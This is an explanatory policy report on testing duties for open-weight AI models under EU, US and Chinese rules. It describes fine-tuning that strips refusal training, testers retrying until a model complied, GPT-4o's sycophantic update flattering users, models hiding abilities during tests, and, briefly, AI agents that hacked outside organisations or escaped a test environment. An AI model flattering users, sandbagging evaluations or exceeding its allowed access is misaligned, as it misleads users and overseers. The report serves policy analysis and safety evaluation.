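# Open-weight AI models and the duty of their providers to cover a shared set of safety and security evaluations

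## What open-weight models are and why testing them is different

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers of such models include Meta and OpenAI in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI in China. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning their developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API). Developers of both kinds commonly test a model before release, for instance to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. But a developer who publishes a model's parameters gives up control of the model, so a mistake in the testing is much harder to repair. Regulators, standards bodies and researchers are now working out what the developers of open-weight models should have to test, and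 whether they should all run the same tests.

### The basic terms

The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. The larger of the two models that OpenAI published in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) it runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who has the file of weights can avoid that expense.

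People often call these releases "open source", usually incorrectly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, reserves the label in *The Open Source AI Definition* for models that come with their training code and information about their training data. Meta's Llama models don't qualify because Meta restricts their use by licence and withholds the training code (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). This distinction matters less for safety than for scientific reproduction, because people can repurpose a model with only its weights, without the data and code needed to reproduce it. Licences also do little to prevent repurposing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

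A provider is the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. For example, Moonshot AI is the provider of the model Kimi K3. A downstream modifier is anyone who changes a released model and then uses the result or passes it on, such as a software firm that adapts Kimi K3 to draft contracts. Modifiers usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and an attacker can use the same procedure to train the same model to stop refusing harmful requests.

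An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A shared evaluation suite is a common set of tests and procedures that several providers apply, so that outsiders can compare the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has something close to one for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a post from July 2026, draws on a suite of 96 short tasks, the easiest of which a data analyst with little security knowledge could manage. AISI used 70 of them to compare models over time. It gave each model five attempts per task and the same limit on how much text it could process, so the scores of an American and a Chinese model can be compared directly. The suite is not fully shared, because AISI runs the tests instead of the providers and the tasks cover only one kind of risk.

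Each kind of risk in a required suite is a dimension, and the condition in which a provider tests the model is the model state. Coverage is the share of the required combinations of the two that the provider has tested to the required standard. For example, a suite might have three dimensions (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself) and require tests of each in two states, as released and after hostile fine-tuning, for a total of six combinations. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests of the larger model as released on all three dimensions, and tests of fine-tuned versions on the first two. OpenAI's coverage of this hypothetical suite would be five sixths if all five tests met the required standard.

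### What changes when the weights are public

Companies that host a closed model filter requests and answers and monitor for abuse. These guardrails are separate programs on the company's servers, so someone who runs downloaded weights can leave them out. Even if a provider publishes a filter with the model, disabling it is trivial, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The only remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which AISI's testers found hardly slowed them down. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering, the testers tried again until it complied.

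The missing guardrails also affect how to read comparisons between models. In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest closed models. But TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that the agencies had tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off. The public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. A closed and an open model with the same score in such a test can therefore pose quite different risks when the public uses them.

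The user of an open-weight model can also change the weights themselves. A model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and further training can overwrite it. Casper and colleagues hold that, with enough data and fine-tuning, an attacker can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the work harder. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also erode a model's safety training unintentionally. The skill required to remove safeguards offers little protection, because one competent team can strip them from a model and post the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation.

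Testing the model as released therefore gives only a lower bound on what people will be able to do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's researchers called this the "one key flaw" of the usual evaluations, and fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful purposes to see how far an attacker could get.

A provider that hosts its own model can also take it back if testing misses a problem. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that none of the tests in the release process tracked sycophancy. The automated tests looked good and a trial with a small group of users went well, so the company released the update even though some expert testers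 felt that the model was slightly off. By Sunday 27 April it knew it had a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours and was complete less than a week after the rollout began.

OpenAI had no such remedy when it released gpt-oss that August. Anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, and Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger model at more than three million a month. If a similar flaw had come to light, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, and Hugging Face could have removed the old one, which would have deterred many casual users. But the copies people had already downloaded would have stayed as they were. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that after release it can neither add protections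 nor revoke access. The two cases differ in that the GPT-4o problem was one of manner, while OpenAI looked hard for much graver dangers before releasing gpt-oss. Still, even a well-funded developer's normal checks on GPT-4o missed a problem that became obvious within days of use.

Finally, nobody can monitor the use of an open-weight model from one place. A company that sells access through an API can verify who its customers are, notice suspicious patterns and close accounts. A provider of open weights cannot do this once people run the model on their own machines, and it tends to learn of misuse late and second-hand, from victims and the agencies that help them. After release, the provider can no longer act on everything it learns about the model, so it has to rely more heavily on pre-release tests than the provider of a closed model, which can also use monitoring and later corrections.

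### What open release is good for, and what it risks

Some research requires the weights. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, can't do much with an API that returns only text. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 with opening a near-frontier model to independent safety research, and AISI relies on open weights for some of its own safety research. Open weights also help competition, because a small firm can build on a model without paying the high cost of training one, and running it may cost very little. AISI priced one long simulated attack at about $85 on two of Anthropic's closed Opus models, and at an estimated $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

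Local control matters to organisations with sensitive data because they can keep both the model and the data on their own premises. They can also adapt the model to a neglected language or a specialised job, and keep using it unchanged if the provider alters or withdraws it. Local control also helps people who defend computer networks. Tse and colleagues describe security teams that inspect and adapt open models on their own systems to find vulnerabilities and respond to incidents, with less dependence on a few vendors.

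It is hard to say how large these benefits are. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models and had to infer it from research on open-source software. Tse and colleagues give one of the fullest lists of benefits, but their framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and Z.AI, which publishes the open-weight GLM models and so has an interest in the matter.

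The evidence of harm is also uneven, and it is strongest for images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For the largest language models, Tse and colleagues expect misuse to come mainly from well-resourced actors, since running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial hardware and expertise. They also warn that many products may depend on a few open models. A flaw in one of those models spreads to every product built on it, and the makers of those products may not install a fix.

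The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. This is a reason to reserve demanding tests for the strongest open models, and it makes the capability gap between them and the most capable closed models important.

### How close the open models are

AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by comparing an open model's release date with that of the closed model it matches. On AISI's short hacking tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by five. AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months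 older. AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The short tasks count for more here than the simulated networks, which are few and have no active defenders. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. But the estimate is based on past results. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and its results don't show how soon an open model will repeat them. The estimate also covers only hacking, so it can't be applied to biology or any other field.

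Attackers are already using open models. In November 2026 three staff at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post on attacks in which AI agents carry out much of the work. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software, which criminals combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

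Some of the attackers buy illicitly resold API access instead of running an open model, and Martin gives no figures for how many do either. The NCSC also stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that the tools gave them no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The report is therefore decent evidence that open models make known attacks cheaper, faster and more persistent, but not that they make new kinds of attack possible. A test that checks only whether a model enables something unprecedented would miss the harm that the NCSC describes.

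### What is law and what is not

Existing laws already include parts of a testing duty. The EU's AI Act sets safety requirements for general-purpose models, though the European Commission notes that some open-source releases are exempt from certain obligations. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks and for incident reporting.

Much more testing is voluntary. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may choose to follow to comply with the Act, describes evaluations for the most advanced models. Many large developers have also published their own safety frameworks, in which each chooses the risks it will test for and the results that would make it hold a model back. For example, Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and biological risks, and Amazon's also covers the automation of AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no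 standardised external audits of whether companies follow these frameworks. OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss was also voluntary, carried out under its own framework.

Tse and colleagues propose that every provider of a frontier open-weight model treat tests under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before release, and they call for standardised evaluation protocols for open models that match the closed frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls on researchers to prioritise testing under malicious fine-tuning. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model's weights. Sixteen months later, Tse and colleagues wrote that there was still no consensus on what risk management open-weight models need.

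## When EU law requires an open-weight provider to test

The EU's AI Act requires only providers of the most powerful AI models to test them, and publishing the weights doesn't remove this duty. To find out whether the duty applies, a provider has to determine whether its release counts as a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether the licence qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption, and whether the model counts as a systemic risk.

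A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act but barely changed these rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows no change to the wording that determines who has to test. Under the amendment, the European Commission judges whether a code of practice covers providers' duties. Previously, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises AI models) and a board of member states' representatives did this. The Commission must still take account of the board's opinion.

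### Is it a general-purpose model on the EU market?

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that definition is hard to apply, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation, so any serious language model will meet both criteria. Some models meet the criteria but aren't general-purpose, and others are general-purpose without meeting them. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times as much computation.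 The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Uploading the weights to a public repository such as Hugging Face counts as doing so, and the provider is the developer, not the repository. The same rule applies to developers based in China or the United States. The Act does not cover models developed and used solely for scientific research.

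A developer can also exclude the EU market in clear and unequivocal terms. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider. For open weights, the exclusion may be little more than a line in the licence, because people in the EU can still download the weights unless somebody blocks them.

The Act has a separate exemption for free and open-source AI systems. It applies to finished systems, such as chatbots, but not to providers of the general-purpose models those systems are built on.

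### Does the licence earn the open-source exemption?

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

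The open-source exemption frees providers from having to prepare technical documentation, give information to other companies and appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data because, as the European Commission points out, a free licence doesn't necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how it respected copyright. They must also cooperate with the authorities.

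Article 53 requires the technical documentation to describe the testing process and results, but it doesn't specify any test that the provider must run. A provider that doesn't qualify for the exemption therefore has more paperwork to do, but doesn't have to run any particular evaluation.

To qualify for the exemption, the provider has to let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free, and has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Act doesn't require the training code, so a model can qualify even if it doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. But the Commission doesn't exempt a provider that limits the model to research, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence from companies with more than a certain number of users. Meta's restrictions on its Llama models may therefore disqualify it from the exemption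 as well as from the "open source" label.

A provider can keep the exemption while forbidding uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, such as weapons development, as long as the terms are proportionate and don't discriminate. It can also verify who its users are.

The provider also can't make money from access to the model. It fails this condition if it charges for commercial use, offers the model only on its own paid or advertising-funded site, or requires users to hand over personal data for anything beyond security. It can still sell optional support or a premium version with more features. The common business model of giving away the weights and charging for a more convenient hosted service therefore seems compatible with the exemption, as long as the free weights remain fully usable.

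### Is it a systemic-risk model?

The exemption ends once a model counts as a systemic risk, which under Article 51 happens if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If a model below that threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact, the Commission can also designate it as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

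Providers must count nearly all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including discarded samples. They can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the computation used to train a larger model that they then use to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. This last exclusion could matter for open models, because distillation can give a model abilities that the computation used in its own training doesn't reflect. The Commission accepts any estimation method whose result is accurate to within 30%.

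A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing needs in advance, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins. The notice may therefore be due long before the provider publishes any weights. If a provider fails to notify it, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

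The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, for example with benchmark results. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as grounds for classifying the model differently. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

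This definition fits open-weight models rather badly, because it ordinarily depends on how a model ranks against others, while the danger of published weights depends on what people can do with them. The Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "high-impact" to rise as the leading models improve. On hacking, AISI put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. A provider whose model took far more than 10^25 operations to train might therefore argue that it no longer matches the most advanced models, and the Commission might agree. The provider would then be free of the testing duty, even if the model could make the cheap attacks that the NCSC described even cheaper. The Commission could respond by designating the model for its impact.

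The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice had the opposite worry, that the threshold would catch too many models. In a statement reproduced in Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*, they explain that they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it, add other criteria or make it easier to contest. The Digital Omnibus kept the threshold at 10^25.

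### Two models compared

Suppose a company outside the EU uploads two language models to Hugging Face. It charges for neither, and the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. The company trained the smaller model with 5×10^24 operations and the larger one with 3×10^25.

Both models used far more than 10^23 FLOP in training, so both are general-purpose models, and the upload places them on the EU market. Both licences meet the conditions of the exemption. Only the larger model exceeds the 10^25 threshold. The smaller model used half that amount, and the larger used three times that amount. Even with the 30% error that the Commission allows in these estimates, the smaller model would reach only 6.5×10^24 FLOP, and the larger would still be at 2.1×10^25.

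| Duty | Smaller model (5×10^24) | Larger model (3×10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | Yes |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | No | Yes |
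| Risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

Unless the Commission designated the smaller model, the company could publish that model without running any safety evaluations and still comply with these rules, even if it had distilled the model from the larger one and the two were close in ability. If the company later trained the smaller model further, it would have to add the new computation to the total, because the Commission treats everything the same provider does to a model as part of one lifecycle. A different compute rule applies to anyone else who modifies the model.

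### What Article 55 requires

The provider of the larger model has to comply with Article 55. Article 55(1)(a) requires the provider to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of the evaluation, the provider has to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave or get around its safeguards, in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

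This is the closest the Act comes to a legal basis for a shared evaluation suite, mainly because of the word "standardised". The word suggests tests that different providers run in the same way, since a procedure that one company invents for its own model is not a standard in the usual sense. The wording applies equally to open and closed models.

But Article 55 doesn't name a protocol, a list of risks or a score that a model must not exceed. Two providers can run different tests, both plausibly state of the art, and get results that nobody can compare. The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own common specifications. Either the standards or the specifications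 could define a specific suite of tests for meeting the general duty.

In its guidelines, the European Commission acknowledged that outside evaluators were still few and new, and that their methods might be inconsistent at first. It said the AI Office would, if necessary, work towards a common approach for them. This would help make their results comparable even without a new standard, but it would not cover the tests that providers run themselves.

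Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance, although following it isn't conclusive proof. The Code's Safety and Security chapter is the most detailed account of what the EU expects from an Article 55 evaluation.

### What the Code means for public weights

Every company that signs the safety chapter has to assess four risks:

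- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The provider also has to look for other systemic risks specific to its model. Under the Code, the things that can create such risks include the provider's release strategy and how easily someone could remove the model's guardrails. A provider of open weights therefore can't analyse its model as if it were going to stay on the company's servers.

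The Code sets a demanding standard for elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. Evaluators have to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and use methods that make the model less likely to hide its abilities during a test. Attackers can retrain published weights, so on a natural reading a provider of open weights has to fine-tune its own model as a capable attacker would. The Code lists fine-tuning as one elicitation technique. Under the Code, providers should also separately test their safeguards against fine-tuning attacks, and test them more thoroughly the more their risk assessment relies on those safeguards.

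The Code doesn't specify how much data, money or time the imitation attacker should have. A provider that tries for a week and one that tries for three months could both believe they had met the standard. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but that covers designing, running and analysing a test and doesn't specify how long the attack itself should last.

Article 55 sets no date for the evaluations, but the Code requires a full risk assessment before the provider places the model on the market, which for open weights means before the upload. The Code also lists withholding the weights at first and giving access in stages as one possible safety measure.

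#### Similarly safe or safer models

A provider can skip some of this work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The provider must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. There must also be no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

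This is sensible for a provider that publishes a slightly weaker version of an open model it has already assessed, but much harder to justify when the reference is a closed model. Even if the scores are identical, publishing the weights removes guardrails and lets others retrain the model, which creates different ways to cause harm. A provider therefore shouldn't be able to treat tests of a closed model as proof that the same weights are safe to publish.

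A provider could in principle also use another company's open model as the reference. Besides the weights, it would need all the other information necessary for a full risk assessment of that model, which may include facts about its training that only the original developer knows.

The rule is weaker for older models. A model on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the provider understands it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If the reference later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped. With open weights, people could download the model long before the provider runs the missing tests.

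#### External evaluation

Besides testing the model themselves, signatories must let qualified, independent evaluators test it for each systemic risk. The evaluators need adequate time, information and computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A provider doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe or safer, or if the provider searched early and couldn't find any who were qualified. A public call open for 20 business days counts as an early search. A provider that finds no qualified evaluators has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

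Publishing the weights doesn't replace this step. It does help with a separate requirement to give independent evaluators free access to the model after release, because the Code accepts a public download as one form of access. But evaluators are also entitled to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the provider built that version for internal tests and never published it, the provider has to arrange access separately.

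#### Protecting the weights from theft

The Code requires providers to protect their weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them. A model is exempt from this requirement if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. Releasing a stronger open model can therefore exempt other companies' weaker models. That makes sense if a thief could download something better for free, but a model that is less capable overall can still be better at one dangerous task.

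### Signatories and everyone else

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI were not on the list, so the Code began without several of the most important developers of open-weight models.

A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to comply with Article 55 and show the European Commission that it does so by "alternative adequate means". The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's own measures with those in the Code, so the Code serves as a benchmark even for non-signatories. These companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how the companies work.

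Signing has some advantages. The Commission focuses on whether a signatory keeps its commitments, and may reduce a fine because of them. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the duties that chapter covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office also promised that during the first year it would treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026.

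### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, however small.

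Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, but not OpenAI's gpt-oss, released a few days after the cut-off.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, didn't name the companies. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, put the number of recipients at more than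 30. If that is right, some of them probably publish open weights.

The best-known cases involve two companies whose leading models are closed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, said the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from a test environment.

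A Commission spokesman told reporters in September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such an order couldn't reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

None of these reports mentions an open-weight model being designated, or its provider being fined or ordered to recall it. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still led with the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is weak evidence that open-weight providers have escaped attention, because the AI Office doesn't have to announce every request and most recipients of the first round are still unknown.

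The office also has limited capacity to check providers' tests. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone.

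## Testing rules in the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China has an equivalent of the testing duty in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. The US government invites companies to submit advanced models for testing but can't require it, and it has reportedly left out open models. California and New York require the largest developers to publish how they assess their models. China requires security assessments, but these apply to services offered to the public and mostly concern the content a chatbot produces.

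### The June 2026 order

The federal scheme is based on an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and defends government networks, decides which models qualify.

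The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together.

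The order rules out using the scheme as a basis for mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines in the United States. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*, a draft from May had already ruled out that approach, but would have given the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30.

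The government can run the classified benchmark on every company's model and compare the scores, so in that sense it is a shared test. But it covers only hacking, and companies can't run it themselves unless the government shows it to them. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so unlike AISI's published scores, the results would be hard for outsiders to use to compare models.

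The order doesn't mention open weights. Its definition of a covered model depends on hacking ability, so a sufficiently capable open model could have qualified. The 30-day review would also have worked for such a model if the developer kept the weights private until the review ended.

### The August framework

The White House presented the framework to companies on 4 August 2026 but didn't publish it, so most of the public information comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and provides that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after release.

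The framework describes a fairly strict procedure for the models it covers. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and logs record who does. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and they have encouraged companies to submit models close to the planned release version. Tests of such models are more informative than tests of early prototypes.

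*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models from US companies, while Axios reported that it covers open models in general. The difference probably has little practical effect, because the scheme is voluntary. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, and that restricting their use is a separate fight over access and government purchasing.

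The exemption may not last. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models later.

The secrecy makes it harder for developers to prepare. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the meeting included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but uninvited companies had no text to read. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the document. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish it so that Congress could use it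 in writing its own rules.

### The case for and against the exemption

The White House declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and most explanations of the exemption come from outsiders. TechCentral.ie thought the government probably wanted to help the United States compete with China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open models. This would fit existing policy, because the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) already called for encouraging open-weight models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave Axios a different explanation, saying the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than Chinese competition.

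Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open-weight models, may also have influenced the decision. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet members the week before the briefing. Nvidia staff then took part in the White House meetings, where open-source models came up. This shows that Nvidia had access to the decision-makers, but not that it changed their minds.

Some critics say the exemption treats companies unequally. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote that a voluntary scheme for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. He objected more fundamentally that the United States has no predictable process, set out in law, for evaluating the security of frontier models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that the exemption could unintentionally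 help Chinese open-source companies.

The exemption is also hard to justify on safety grounds. A review before release is most valuable for a model that its developer can't take back. Government testers can assess such a model before its weights are public, as CAISI and its British counterpart did with Kimi K3 in July. The best defence of the exemption is that few American open models would count as state-of-the-art. If so, it does little harm at present, but it would also apply to the first open model that did reach the frontier. A capability threshold without an exemption would cover that model and still exclude today's weaker ones.

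Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that open-weight models probably need different safety rules from closed ones. Hedlin also proposes that the government set objective criteria for performance and safety, and promise to pay a total of tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet them. This would give developers a reason to put their models through a common set of tests without requiring them to pass before release. But a company that didn't need the money could still release a model that failed.

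### The September accord and the October task force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that these controls work, as does an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee oversees the process.

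Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open-weight models, signed the accord, so it appears to provide for outside scrutiny of models that the August framework leaves out. But each company can choose its own controls, and the external auditor assesses whether those controls work. Signatories are also expected to monitor models during deployment, which they can't do when the models run on other people's computers. They agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and those meetings could produce common tests. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

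Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

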